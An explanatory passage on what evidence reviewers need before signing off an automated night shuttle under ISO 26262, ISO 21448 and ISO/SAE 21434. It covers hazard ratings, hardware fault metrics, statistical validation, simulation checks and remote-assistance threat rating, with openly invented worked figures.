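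Becker and colleagues rated insufficient braking no higher than ASIL B for city buses, but the buses they assessed had trained drivers and a brake pedal that still worked. They warn that relying on the driver to control the hazard may not be justified at Levels 4 and 5. For cars, ratings for the same hazard in SAE's guidelines range from QM to ASIL D. In a German dissertation on electromechanical brakes, Schrade concluded that such a system must guarantee at least low decelerations at ASIL D.

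These ratings are judgements rather than measurements. Stolte and colleagues relied entirely on experts to rate severity and controllability, and the group needed several rounds to agree. They also lowered one rating by changing the design. Keeping the lorry out of the traffic lane was first an ASIL D goal for its sensors, control logic and steering. They then limited the steering angle so that the lorry could only drift slowly and other drivers had time to react. The limit became ASIL D and the original goal fell to ASIL B, which was worthwhile because a steering limit is much simpler to build and verify than a perception system.

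The shuttle's safety goal could read: "After any single fault, the shuttle can still brake to a standstill and remain there." It also needs a time. The fault-tolerant time interval is the shortest time between a fault and a possible hazardous event if no safeguard acts. In the worst case, the main brake fails just as the shuttle needs it for a pedestrian. The interval is then

t = (d − v·r − v² / (2a)) / v

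where d is the distance at which the shuttle detects the pedestrian, v its speed, r its normal reaction time and a the deceleration of the backup brake. With d = 25 m, v = 11.1 m/s, r = 0.5 s and a = 3.6 m/s², the reaction takes 5.6 m and the braking 17.1 m. This leaves 2.3 m, which the shuttle covers in 0.207 s. The team therefore allows 200 ms from the fault until the backup brake reaches its full force, the limit that the authenticated brake messages exceeded. A backup brake that managed only 3.5 m/s² would shorten the interval to about 160 ms, so the reviewer needs evidence for the deceleration as well as for the timing.

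### Numerical targets for the hardware

Electronic parts fail at random, at rates that engineers can estimate. Design and software mistakes are different, because every copy of the product has them from the start and no failure rate describes them. Against mistakes, the standard recommends development and test methods, more strongly at higher ASILs, and a team that replaces a recommended method must justify the replacement. For random hardware failures it sets numerical targets, and at ASIL D there are three:

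- The single-point fault metric must be at least 99%. It measures how much of the hardware's total failure rate cannot violate the safety goal on its own.
- The latent fault metric must be at least 90%. Latent faults are ones that nobody notices and that do harm only together with a second fault, such as a backup brake that died last week.
- The rate of random failures that violate the safety goal must be below 10⁻⁸ per hour. Engineers count in FIT, where 1 FIT is one failure in a billion hours, so the limit is 10 FIT.

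Let λ be the total failure rate of the safety-related hardware, λs the rate of faults that violate the goal on their own because no safeguard catches them, and λl the rate of latent faults. Then

single-point fault metric = 1 − λs / λ

latent fault metric = 1 − λl / (λ − λs)

The following invented figures, in FIT, cover all the electronics behind the shuttle's braking goal.

| Part | All failures (λ) | Violate the goal alone (λs) | Latent (λl) |
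|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Main brake electronics | 200 | 1 | 5 |
| Backup brake electronics | 150 | 0 | 30 |
| Power supply shared by both | 50 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 400 | 6 | 35 |

The latent fault metric is 1 − 35/394, or 91.1%, which passes. The failure rate also passes, with single faults contributing 6 FIT and pairs of faults adding less than half a FIT over a service life of 60,000 hours. But the single-point fault metric is 1 − 6/400, or 98.5%, which fails. The shared power supply accounts for most of the shortfall because it can disable both brakes at once. If the team gives the backup brake its own supply, this adds 50 FIT of parts and 5 FIT of latent faults, but reduces the faults that can violate the goal alone from 6 FIT to 2 FIT. The single-point fault metric rises to 99.6%, and the latent fault metric stays at 91.1%.

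As with fatal crashes, testing alone would take far too long to confirm a rate of 10 FIT. The calculated rate depends on the failure rates and on the share of faults that the safeguards are supposed to catch, so the reviewer should ask where both figures came from. Injecting faults on purpose can test whether the safeguards catch that share.

### Why the shuttle must keep working after a fault

When a driver-assistance feature fails in a conventional car, it can often switch itself off and leave the driving to the driver. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025), which is about BMW's first Level 3 system, gives the example of a lane-keeping feature. No driver could hold the car against an extreme steering command, so a simple limiter, built to ASIL D, blocks such commands. The driver can correct smaller errors, so the rest of the feature usually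 needs no ASIL. Werling, Faller and colleagues explain that this division no longer works from Level 3 upwards, because the driver is only a limited fallback and every component that detects danger or reacts to it has to meet high requirements.

A shuttle that switched itself off at 40 km/h would roll on without steering or brakes, so it has to stay in control until it has stopped somewhere safe. Engineers call this a minimal risk manoeuvre. *Code of Practice for the Development of Automated Driving Functions* (Cao, Griffon and colleagues, 2021) recommends asking whether the vehicle can also perform the manoeuvre under fault conditions, when some of the usual sensor information may be missing.

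Braking from 40 km/h with the backup brake takes about three seconds. That is enough on a quiet street, but a shuttle that stops on a tram track or in the middle of a junction creates a new danger. If the nearest safe place is a minute away, the steering, the backup brake, a power supply and enough sensors and computing must all keep working for that minute. With the figures above, the probability that the backup brake's electronics fail in that time is about 2.5 in a billion. Over an eight-hour shift on the backup brake, it would be 480 times as high.

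Such calculations assume that failures are independent. Werling and colleagues illustrate how much this assumption reduces the testing needed, using three sensors that missed 0, 1 and 2 of 1,000 pedestrians. If the vehicle brakes whenever two of the three detect someone, the calculated probability of a miss is about 1 in 90,000. Demonstrating the same figure by testing the whole system would take around 100,000 successful stops. A single cause that affects two sensors, such as thick fog or, in the shuttle's case, water in a shared connector, would invalidate the calculation. The reviewer therefore needs a separate analysis of what the main and backup systems have in common.

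### Reviews, audit and assessment

ISO 26262 requires three kinds of independent check, which it calls confirmation measures. *EPB System Functional Safety Note (19)*, an article from the Chinese automotive publisher 42how, distinguishes them by what each one examines. A confirmation review examines one document, such as the hazard analysis, for correctness and completeness. The functional safety audit examines whether the team followed its planned processes. The functional safety assessment uses the results of both to judge whether the vehicle achieves functional safety, including whether its safeguards are suitable and effective.

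The depot analysis by Pandey and colleagues contains an error that a confirmation review should catch. Their vans stop if they lose contact with the depot's computer for more than three seconds. The stated justification is that a van at 15 mph travels 10 m in that time, which is as far as its own sensors reach, but it actually travels 20 m.

The standard grades the independence of the person who checks:

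- I0: The check is advisable, and if the company carries it out, someone other than the author must do it.
- I1: Someone other than the author must carry out the check.
- I2: The checker must also come from another team and report to a different direct superior.
- I3: The checker must come from another department or organisation, with independent management, resources and authority over release.

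At ASIL D, the functional safety assessment needs I3 independence. The review of the hazard analysis needs I3 whatever the rating, because if independence depended on the rating, an author who rated a hazard too low would also weaken the review meant to catch that mistake. An I3 assessor may work for the developer, as long as the shuttle's project managers do not control her budget or career.

According to Kugler Maag's *Assessment of functional safety according to ISO 26262:2018*, a consultancy's guide, each release for production needs a positive assessment report if the highest rating is ASIL C or D. The shuttle's daylight report is therefore not enough for the night release. The standard recommends a report at ASIL B and does not require one at ASIL A.

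The assessor can recommend acceptance, conditional acceptance or rejection. Conditional acceptance is possible only if the evidence shows functional safety despite the open issues. After a rejection, the developer must correct the problems and have the assessment repeated. Those who make the release decision determine how much weight to give this verdict alongside those of the other specialists.

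### The closure list

Spoken assurances don't count, according to ZVEI's *Best Practice Guideline*, from the German electrical industry's association. For the shuttle's braking goal, the closure evidence could look like this:

| Record | Who produces it | Who reviews it | Insufficient if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item definition and impact analysis | Systems engineer | Independent reviewer (I3) | It calls the brakes unchanged and ignores the darkness. |
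| Hazard analysis and safety goals | Functional safety engineer, with operating staff | Independent reviewer (I3) | A rating relies on a driver, or on a safeguard that the same fault disables. |
| Safety concept | System architect | Independent reviewer (I3) | It sets no time limit for the backup brake or doesn't define a safe place to stop. |
| Hardware metrics and analysis of shared causes | Hardware engineer | Independent reviewer (I3) | Failure rates have no source, or the power supply is missing. |
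| Software test results | Software test team | Functional safety engineer | They belong to another version, or nobody has explained the failed tests. |
| Fault-injection results | Test engineer | Brake engineer and functional safety engineer | They give only average times, or message authentication was off. |
| Safety validation report | Vehicle test team | Reviewer from another team (I2) | No run used a full shuttle on the steepest part of the route. |
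| Audit report | Auditor (I3) | Functional safety manager | Its findings have no corrective actions. |
| Functional safety part of the safety case | Safety case author | Independent reviewer (I3) | It cites documents from an older baseline. |
| Assessment report | Assessor (I3) | Release manager | It covers only daylight, or its conditions have no owner. |

The list will usually contain open items. Suppose the shuttle's automatic self-test of the backup brake is unfinished. Until it is ready, a technician tests the brake before every shift, and the software keeps the shuttle in the depot unless it finds that day's result. The item has an owner and a date after which permission to operate without the self-test expires. The assessor could accept this because the manual test would still reveal a failed backup brake within a day, the interval used in the latent fault calculation.

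Suppose a shuttle's backup brake takes 230 ms in two of 40 test runs, and nobody knows why. The project manager proposes releasing the shuttle with a top speed of 30 km/h and repairing the brake later. The assessor should refuse, even though 230 ms is well within the fault-tolerant time interval of about 1.3 seconds at that speed, because the unknown cause may produce a delay of two seconds next time, or no braking at all. Once the team has found the cause and shown that it cannot add more than 30 ms, the lower speed might be a reasonable condition for release.

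### The next edition of ISO 26262

The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 still applies, but its successor is well advanced. On 14 October 2026 ISO opened a 12-week ballot on the draft of Part 8, which covers supporting processes such as change management, so voting runs into January 2027. The draft of Part 10, the general guidance, has reached the same stage. *Road vehicles*, a project page of the German standards body DIN, gives the part that contains the hazard analysis a new working title, "Product development at the item level". In January 2024 UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* predicted publication sometime in 2027 and listed artificial intelligence among the topics for revision. The drafts may still change, so the shuttle's developer should work to the 2018 edition and name it in the safety case.

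## What must be shown before the intended behaviour is signed off as safe?

The SOTIF reviewer signs off on the claim that the shuttle poses no unreasonable risk when it works as built. Her standard is ISO 21448, whose first edition was published in June 2022 and is still current. The developer must look for situations that the shuttle handles badly, then improve the design or restrict the service until the remaining risk is acceptable, including the risk from situations nobody has thought of.

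ISO (2022) distinguishes two kinds of shortcoming. An insufficiency of specification is a gap or mistake in what the developer specified. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as a sensor's range. Either can stay harmless for years until a specific condition in a scenario, called a triggering condition, makes it hazardous.

Suppose the shuttle's specification requires it to detect pedestrians between working street lamps from 25 m away, but does not mention failed lamps. One night a lamp is out, and a pedestrian in a dark coat crosses the unlit stretch. The shuttle brakes too late, although every component works as designed. The darkness and the coat together are the triggering condition.

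The standard also covers misuse that a developer can reasonably foresee, such as a passenger unbuckling a seat belt during the ride. It excludes cyberattacks and deliberate abuse.

### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas.

| Area | Scenarios | Example for the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known, not hazardous | A pedestrian in a light coat crosses under a working lamp. |
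| 2 | Known, hazardous | A pedestrian in a dark coat crosses under a failed lamp. |
| 3 | Unknown, hazardous | The same crossing, before anyone on the team had thought of failed lamps |
| 4 | Unknown, not hazardous | An unusual light display that nobody expected and the shuttle handles well |

The failed lamp moved from area 3 to area 2 when somebody thought of it, but that made the shuttle no safer. It moves to area 1 only once the team has reduced the risk and shown that the change works. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) automates the move from area 3 to area 2. Its tool generates scenarios, runs them in simulation and flags those in which the navigation software crosses a safety boundary, but engineers still have to find the remedy.

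Some scenarios may remain in areas 2 and 3 at sign-off. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), the standard calls for explicitly evaluating the risk from known scenarios and showing through statistical testing that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. How often a scenario occurs and how badly it can hurt someone matter as much as the number of scenarios.

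Analysts can search for triggering conditions in several ways. One method named in the standard is system-theoretic process analysis, in which analysts go through the system's control actions, such as braking, and ask when giving or omitting each one would be unsafe. *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024) tried this method out on an autonomous vehicle.

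Effects that depend on a combination of conditions are easy to miss. Werling and colleagues demonstrate this with artificial data about one sensor and four conditions, including speed and rain. When they changed one condition at a time, they used 100 test runs and found two that mattered. When they spread 96 runs over all 16 combinations, they also found another, whose effect depended on speed, and their estimates were about a third more precise.

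### A dark coat under a failed lamp

Suppose the shuttle's team measures the shortest distance at which the new cameras detect a dummy on the test track. The figures are invented.

| Clothing | Lamp working | Lamp failed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Light coat | 45 m | 32 m |
| Dark coat | 27 m | 16 m |

The shuttle needs 21 m to stop from 40 km/h. Only the combination of a dark coat and a failed lamp is dangerous, because the shuttle then detects the pedestrian at 16 m and hits them at about 23 km/h. A team that started with a light coat under a working lamp and changed one condition at a time would never have tested that combination.

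Better headlamps or a thermal camera would address the cause but take months to add. Making the detection software more sensitive would be quicker, but the shuttle might brake hard for shadows and throw standing passengers to the floor. The team therefore chooses a functional restriction. The shuttle slows to 30 km/h wherever the cameras measure too little light, and from that speed it can stop in 13 m.

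Under ISO 21448, the team must revisit the specification and the hazard analysis after such a change. For example, a slow shuttle on a dark street may tempt drivers behind it to overtake near a crossing. The light measurement is now safety-relevant, so it needs its own tests. The functional safety engineer also has to repeat her brake calculation, because she assumed detection from 25 m. At 30 km/h, with detection from 16 m, the backup brake has 260 ms to take over, so her limit of 200 ms still holds.

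### Acceptance criteria and validation targets

An acceptance criterion states how much risk is tolerable, for instance at most one serious injury to a pedestrian in 10 million km of night service. A validation target is a result that testing can produce as evidence that the vehicle meets the criterion, such as a certain number of encounters without a late reaction.

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) summarises several rationales that ISO 21448 lists for choosing a criterion. A developer can reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable, match the safety of a comparable system already in use, limit the added risk to a small fraction of the lowest natural death rate, or show that the system reduces risk overall, which is called positive risk balance.

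In the standard's worked example, an automatic emergency braking system may brake without cause no more often than human drivers have rear-end collisions. Dividing all the kilometres driven in a year by the number of such collisions gives the average distance between them. Betschinske and colleagues point out that this limit is cautious in one respect, because most needless braking does not end in a collision. The shuttle needs a similar criterion for needless braking alongside its criterion for pedestrians, or the team could meet one by doing worse on the other.

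A single criterion for the whole service gives test engineers little guidance. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes how developers divide it into targets for classes of scenarios, each with a required level of statistical confidence.

### What a record without accidents proves

Suppose injuries occur independently of each other at a constant rate of λ per kilometre. The probability of driving n kilometres without one is then e^(−λn). The 95% upper limit on the rate is the value of λ at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

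e^(−λn) = 0.05

λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

The 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for fatal crashes follow from the same rule.

If a test shuttle with a safety driver covers 60,000 km at night and injures nobody, the upper limit on its injury rate is 3/60,000, or one injury in 20,000 km. That is 500 times the rate the criterion allows. To meet the criterion this way, the team would need 30 million km without a serious injury to a pedestrian, which would take one shuttle about 514 years at 160 km a night. If one such injury occurred, the 3 in the formula would become 4.74 and the required distance would rise to 47 million km. The team would have to set the rule for passing in advance, because extending a test only after a bad result gives the shuttle a second chance to pass and lowers the real confidence below 95%.

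The team must also check the assumptions behind the formula. It assumes a constant rate, but the rate will vary if most dark-clothed pedestrians are on the street when the bars close. The safety driver will also have prevented some collisions, and the team must work out which.

Some reports use a different estimate. For a component that ran for 2,000 hours without failing, Werling and colleagues calculate a rate of one failure in 2,000 hours, which is an average over the rates that could explain the record. The 95% upper limit for the same record is one failure in 667 hours. Either figure can be appropriate, but the reviewer has to know which one the report uses.

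### Dividing the risk among scenarios

The numbers become more manageable when the team looks at one scenario at a time. Werling and colleagues multiply the factors that lead to an injury:

injuries per km = encounters per km × P(late reaction) × P(collision) × P(serious injury)

Each probability assumes that the previous step has happened. Suppose the shuttle's team assigns 40% of the permitted risk to pedestrians in dark clothing who cross close ahead. Measurements on the route show one such encounter every 2,000 km. If 40% of late reactions end in a collision and half of these collisions cause serious injury, the shuttle may react late in no more than one in 2,500 of these encounters.

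By the zero-event rule, 7,500 encounters without a late reaction would support that figure. Collecting them on the route would take 15 million km of driving, while a test track could provide them in 625 hours at five minutes per run.

This large saving depends on two conditions. First, the runs must vary as real encounters do, since 7,500 repetitions with the same dummy at the same spot would provide little evidence of how the shuttle reacts to a child or a person pushing a bicycle. Second, the encounter rate must be right. If people in dark coats step out every 500 km, the shuttle can be allowed to react late only once in 10,000 encounters, and the team needs 30,000 clean runs.

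Vehicles already in service can help measure how often a scenario occurs, but Werling and colleagues warn that these vehicles cannot show how well newer sensors will perform. The shuttle's daytime fleet has the old cameras and does not run at night, so the team needs new recordings for both purposes.

### What makes a simulation credible

Few companies can afford thousands of track runs for every software version. Werling and colleagues therefore record the sensor data from each run and feed it to later versions. For the shuttle, this works as long as the cameras stay the same. A longer exposure time changes the images, so the old recordings would no longer match the cameras' output.

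Simulation can also change the scenario. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) explain in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* how Waymo takes recordings from a closed track and alters the position or speed of other road users until an emergency manoeuvre becomes necessary. Waymo generates artificial sensor data for situations too dangerous or impractical to stage. A simulation that gives the driving software the pedestrian's position could test the decision to brake, but not whether the software can detect a pedestrian in a dark coat.

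Waymo checked its simulation by repeating about 70 scenarios on a track with the same software and soft dummies. The simulation had to produce at least as many collisions as the track tests. In most runs, the simulated vehicle also had to be at least as far forward as the real one, so that the simulation did not overstate the braking performance. To make delays realistic, Waymo gave each simulated software module a delay that the real module stays below 95% of the time. In about ten repetitions of the whole evaluation, the collision score for a group of scenarios rarely changed by more than 1.5%.

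These checks are sensible, but similar totals can hide errors that cancel out. If the simulation adds five collisions that did not happen on the track and misses three that did, it passes the first check but is wrong about three dangerous situations. The SOTIF reviewer should ask for a run-by-run comparison. She should also insist on night-time comparisons, because a simulation that reproduces daylight well may get camera noise and headlight glare wrong.

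### Reference drivers and scenario coverage

Simulated encounters have to be judged against a standard of good driving. Waymo uses its model of a constantly attentive driver, though Kusano and colleagues note that no real driver is attentive all the time. In reconstructions of fatal crashes where the modelled driver had to respond to someone else's mistake, the model reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%. Waymo gives the model a faster reaction in scenarios with pedestrians and cyclists, so the software has to meet a higher standard there.

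With such a model, the team can reach a clear verdict on each scenario without knowing how often it occurs. The model is less helpful in the dark, where an attentive person might not see the dark coat until it is 16 m away either. The shuttle could then match the model driver and still hit the pedestrian, so the team needs a separate criterion for whether that result is acceptable.

Scenario coverage is the share of a defined set of situations that the tests include. When Waymo expanded from suburban Phoenix to San Francisco and central Phoenix, it kept the relevant old scenarios and looked for differences. It found eight to nine times as many pedestrians, and scenes with more than 20 of them within ten seconds were 50 times as common in San Francisco. Waymo then added tests in which someone suddenly breaks out of a crowd. The shuttle's team can extend its tests to night driving in the same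 way, starting from its daylight scenarios.

High coverage shows that the team has tested the scenarios on its list, but not that the list is complete. It also reveals when a new software version gets worse at something. The team cannot derive an accident rate from coverage without knowing how often each scenario occurs, and Waymo does not weight its scenarios by how often they occur.

The zero-event rule can roughly limit how often the shuttle would meet hazardous scenarios missing from the list. If the team drives a planned final 9,000 km at night and meets no new type of hazardous scenario, it can be 95% confident that new types appear at most once per 3,000 km on average. One shuttle could still meet one about every 19 nights, so the reviewer would want either more driving or good reasons to think that the shuttle can handle most of them.

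Betschinske and colleagues examined methods for reducing the amount of real driving, found gaps or other substantial shortcomings in all of them, and concluded that none can fully replace real driving. They also quote a draft of ISO/TS 5083 in which a similar amount of test driving is considered appropriate for Level 3 as for current Level 2 systems, even though the usual calculation gives distances too long to drive. A developer who follows that suggestion must therefore rely on scenario tests and simulation for most of the argument.

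### BMW's framework for a traffic-jam system

The most detailed public example is the framework Werling and colleagues describe for developing and approving BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The acceptance criterion is a positive risk balance at three levels: crashes with at least a light injury, at least a severe injury, and a death. At each level, the system's crash rate multiplied by a safety factor must be lower than the rate for human drivers. The comparison leaves out crashes that other road users cause and the system cannot prevent.

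BMW's engineers divide the permitted risk among hazardous scenarios. In their example, human drivers have 150 severe or fatal injuries per billion hours of driving, so the limit before the safety factor is applied is 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ such injuries per hour. In one scenario, the car ahead swerves around a vehicle blocking part of the lane, and the automated car has to notice the obstacle. Fleet data suggest this happens once every 50 hours.

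The engineers test which conditions affect each sensor, re-enact the scenario 1,000 times on a track and build a statistical model of the sensors' errors. They then simulate 100,000 encounters. In the example, 5.6 in 100,000 encounters lead to a severe or fatal injury. At one encounter every 50 hours, that is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ injuries per hour, more than seven times the limit for all scenarios together.

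The simulation also shows that the car's speed affects the risk most, while more accurate control would hardly reduce it. A lower top speed would make the system much less useful, but in the fleet data the blocking vehicles usually come from a congested neighbouring lane. The engineers therefore cap the difference in speed between the car and the neighbouring lanes at a value that brings the risk within the limit.

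The figures are simplified for explanation, and BMW has not published the real system's estimated risk. Werling and colleagues report that the cars in service are performing within expected norms, but give no counts of incidents or hours driven. The framework therefore shows how a manufacturer can make a quantitative argument that passes approval, but outsiders cannot use it to check how safe the product is. The BMW system also has an easier task than the shuttle because it is limited to motorways, where pedestrians are rare.

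Werling and colleagues criticise ISO 21448 because it tells developers to break a vehicle-level criterion down into performance requirements for components but doesn't explain how. They also found it impractical to keep faults and insufficiencies in separate safety concepts, because either can make the car brake too late. The shuttle's two reviewers can still sign separately, but they should work from the same list of hazardous situations.

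### Positive risk balance and unreasonable risk

A positive risk balance is a comparison that data can in principle settle, whereas the absence of unreasonable risk is a judgement about what society should accept. Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues (2024) note in *Risk Management Core* that nobody has concisely defined what level of risk is unreasonable for automated driving, while EU rules require the manufacturer to set its own acceptance criteria. A positive risk balance is attractive because it provides a numerical criterion in place of the missing definition.

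A combined injury rate can also hide increased harm to one group. Suppose human drivers on comparable streets at night seriously injure 12 pedestrians and 18 vehicle occupants per 100 million km, while the shuttle seriously injures 15 pedestrians and 5 occupants over the same distance. The total falls from 30 to 20, but pedestrians, who did not choose to use the service, are worse off. Separate criteria for pedestrians and occupants would reveal this. Waymo sets separate targets for vehicles and for vulnerable road users for a similar reason.

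The benchmark also depends on the operating conditions. Werling and colleagues point out that limiting a system to places where people drive well makes a positive risk balance harder to achieve. Conversely, if people drive worse in the dark, the shuttle may cause more injuries per kilometre at night than by day and still compare well. Even then, a known and easily avoidable danger would remain unreasonable. If slowing down under failed lamps adds two minutes per trip, the developer can hardly refuse because the shuttle already causes fewer injuries on average than a human driver.

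The shuttle's safety case should therefore keep the absence of unreasonable risk as its top claim and use a positive risk balance as one of the criteria below it. The legal standard of a competent and careful driver is a further benchmark, and it is stricter than an average that includes drunk and distracted drivers.

### What learned components add

The shuttle's pedestrian detector is a neural network, so its behaviour depends on its training data as well as its code. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts the methods of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to such components. According to Werling and colleagues, it focuses less on the implementation and more on the data and development tools. However, it assumes that someone has already turned the acceptable risk for the vehicle into a performance requirement for the network. The shuttle's requirement starts from the limit of one late reaction in 2,500 encounters.

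The reviewer needs to know where the training images came from, who labelled them, how the team found labelling errors, and which conditions are rare or missing. Overall accuracy can obscure failures in rare conditions. If a test set of 200,000 pedestrians includes only 900 in dark clothing at night, missing a fifth of those 900 lowers a network's overall detection rate by just 0.09 percentage points.

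Test images must also be independent of the training images. Two frames recorded a second apart show the same person in the same coat, so putting one in each set makes the network look better than it is. Werling and colleagues recommend restricting developers' access to the validation data, because even occasional glances at the results can influence the design. For redundant sensors, they train each network on separate data to make simultaneous errors less likely.

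### Arguing for a single end-to-end model

Some newer systems use a single model to turn camera images into driving decisions. The team may then have no separate detection result to measure, which makes it hard to tell whether a late reaction came from poor perception or a poor decision. Retraining the model to fix one problem can also change its behaviour elsewhere, so evidence from the previous version is difficult to reuse. The team can still test the whole vehicle, but it cannot reduce that testing nearly as much by analysing components separately.

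In October 2026 Japan proposed that the UN group working on automated driving rules address end-to-end driving systems. According to a summary of the proposal by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, end-to-end models can respond flexibly to traffic and depend less on detailed maps. The concerns are that outsiders cannot follow the model's decisions, reliably reproduce its behaviour or easily find the cause of an accident. Japan suggests first identifying the issues, then discussing whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, and only then considering amendments. The proposal does not yet include a test that a manufacturer could apply.

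*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents two reusable argument patterns in GSN for vision-language-action models, which take instructions in ordinary language as well as camera images. One pattern covers rejecting dangerous instructions and the other covers accepting safe ones. A request to reverse, for example, may be safe on an empty street but deadly if a pedestrian is behind the vehicle.

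The patterns are a useful start on a new hazard, but Yu and colleagues applied them only to SimLingo, a research system that drives in a simulator with a camera as its sensor. They leave ambiguous instructions, hostile instructions and inconsistencies in perception for later work. In their safety case, the claim that SimLingo processes camera information properly is a separate goal, which the two patterns do not support. A shuttle on a fixed route can avoid the new hazard by not taking driving instructions from passengers.

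*When and How Severely* (2026) addresses perception more directly by limiting the sensor noise that a driving model may face. A single limit was needlessly strict for four of six scenarios, so the paper sets one for each scenario. To pass, a scenario must stay within its noise limit, and severe changes to the planned path must make up no more than a permitted share. The paper does not explain how to derive that share, the most important number, from a socially acceptable level of risk, so the developer still has to justify it.

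A more practical approach is to rely on the model for less. In BMW's simplified design, one part of the system drives comfortably, and the car brakes if at least two of three largely independent sensor channels detect that it is too close to an obstacle. The part that drives comfortably is then not responsible for avoiding that collision. A developer could treat an end-to-end model in the same way, provided the independent channels can recognise the danger. They could stop the car for an obstacle, but they would not detect that the model had misunderstood a police officer's hand signal.

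### The closure list and conditional acceptance

Clause 12 of ISO 21448 covers the final evaluation. Reviewers examine the records from all the earlier work, and the developer argues that the intended behaviour is safe enough. The result is a recommendation for release. For the shuttle's night service, the closure evidence could look like this:

| Record | What it must contain | Insufficient if |
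|---|---|---|
| Specification and ODD | Required behaviour at each light level | It assumes that every street lamp works. |
| Hazard evaluation and acceptance criteria | Separate criteria for pedestrians, passengers and needless braking | The team chose the criteria after seeing the results. |
| Analysis of triggering conditions | Conditions, combinations and the team's response to each | It considers darkness and clothing only separately. |
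| Validation targets | The calculation that links each target to a criterion | It gives a number of kilometres without a reason. |
| Track test results | Varied pedestrians, positions and light levels | All the dummies are upright adults. |
| Simulation report | Comparisons with real runs at night, one by one | It gives only totals or daylight comparisons. |
| Night-driving log | Distance, interventions and unfamiliar scenarios | Nobody has worked out what the interventions prevented. |
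| Data report for the neural network | Sources, labels, gaps and separation of test data | It reports only overall accuracy. |
| Evaluation of residual risk | Known and unknown scenarios, with uncertainty | It treats a clean test record as zero risk. |
| Field monitoring plan | Warning signs and a person who can stop the service | Monitoring is supposed to supply evidence missing at release. |
| SOTIF argument and recommendation | Conclusions, open items and the exact baseline | It relies on tests without the 30 km/h restriction. |

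Conditional acceptance makes sense when the team understands a weakness, can set operating limits that avoid it and has complete evidence for service within those limits. The shuttle's 30 km/h limit in poor light qualifies because the shuttle automatically measures the light and slows down. A restriction to dry roads qualifies if the operator can check the whole route and the shuttle can detect a wet surface and stop safely when rain starts during a trip.

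The reviewer should refuse a condition that nobody can enforce. The developer cannot keep pedestrians in dark clothing off a public street, so if the shuttle is safe except around them, it is not ready.

A project manager may instead offer to start with two shuttles rather than twenty. Driving a tenth of the kilometres cuts the expected number of injuries to a tenth, but each encounter is as dangerous as before. A small fleet is a reasonable extra precaution for a service that already meets its criteria. But if the shuttle still reacts late in one encounter in 500, when the limit is one in 2,500, the reviewer should withhold her acceptance even for two shuttles.

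## What must be shown before cybersecurity is signed off?

An attacker studies the shuttle, targets its weakest point and tries again after a repair, unlike a random fault or a pedestrian who is hard to see. The cybersecurity reviewer therefore needs evidence that the developer has reduced the risk of attack on this baseline to a reasonable level and can detect and respond to new attacks after release.

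Her standard is ISO/SAE 21434, which covers a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems from concept to decommissioning. The current edition is still the first, ISO's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021). The work runs in this order:

1. The item definition describes the system under analysis. According to *Identification and Verification of Attack-Tree Threat Models in Connected Vehicles* (2022), it covers the boundary, the functions, a preliminary architecture and the surroundings with which the system interacts.
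2. The threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) identifies possible attacks and rates their risk.
3. Cybersecurity goals state what protection the vehicle must achieve, and a cybersecurity concept assigns safeguards to its parts.
4. Verification checks the design and software against their requirements. Validation checks whether the vehicle achieves its goals and whether the goals are adequate. Penetration testers, who try to break in with the developer's permission, contribute to both.
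5. The cybersecurity case argues from this evidence that the vehicle is secure enough.
6. An independent assessor judges the case and the work behind it.
7. The release for post-development hands the vehicle over to production, operation and maintenance. Packt's *Product release*, a chapter from a practical guide, explains that this approval requires both the case and the assessment.

A mistake in the item definition, the first step, carries through to the later steps. If the shuttle's definition ends at its antenna, nobody will analyse the people and computers at the other end of the radio link.

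### Rating a threat to the remote-assistance link

When a delivery van blocks the lane, the shuttle stops and requests help. A remote assistant looks at the camera images and sends guidance for getting past the van. A British paper from October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, distinguishes remote assistants, who supply information while the ADS keeps driving, from remote drivers, who perform the driving task.

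*Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023) describes how a TARA proceeds. Analysts identify assets and the damage an attack on them could cause, then the threats that could lead to that damage. They rate the impact, trace the paths an attacker could take, rate how feasible each path is, and combine the impact and feasibility ratings into a risk value from 1 to 5. Finally, they decide how to treat the risk.

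For the shuttle, the asset is the guidance. The threat is that someone other than an authorised assistant sends it, and the damage is that the shuttle drives into oncoming traffic. The team rates the impact separately for safety, finances, operations and privacy. It rates the safety impact as severe, because people could die, and uses this worst rating for the threat as a whole.

*Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) lists the five factors that attack feasibility depends on. The team scores each factor, giving more points for a harder attack. On the paper's scale, a total of up to 13 points means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The scores below are invented.

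| Factor | Forging messages on the radio link | Misusing an assistant's workstation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Time needed | 19 | 4 |
| Expertise | 6 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the system | 7 | 3 |
| Window of opportunity | 4 | 1 |
| Equipment | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 14 |
| Feasibility | Very low | Medium |

An attacker can choose the easier path, so the threat as a whole has medium feasibility. A threat with the worst impact and high feasibility has a risk of 5, and each step down in feasibility lowers the risk by one, so this threat has a risk of 4. Stronger encryption on the radio link would not reduce that risk.

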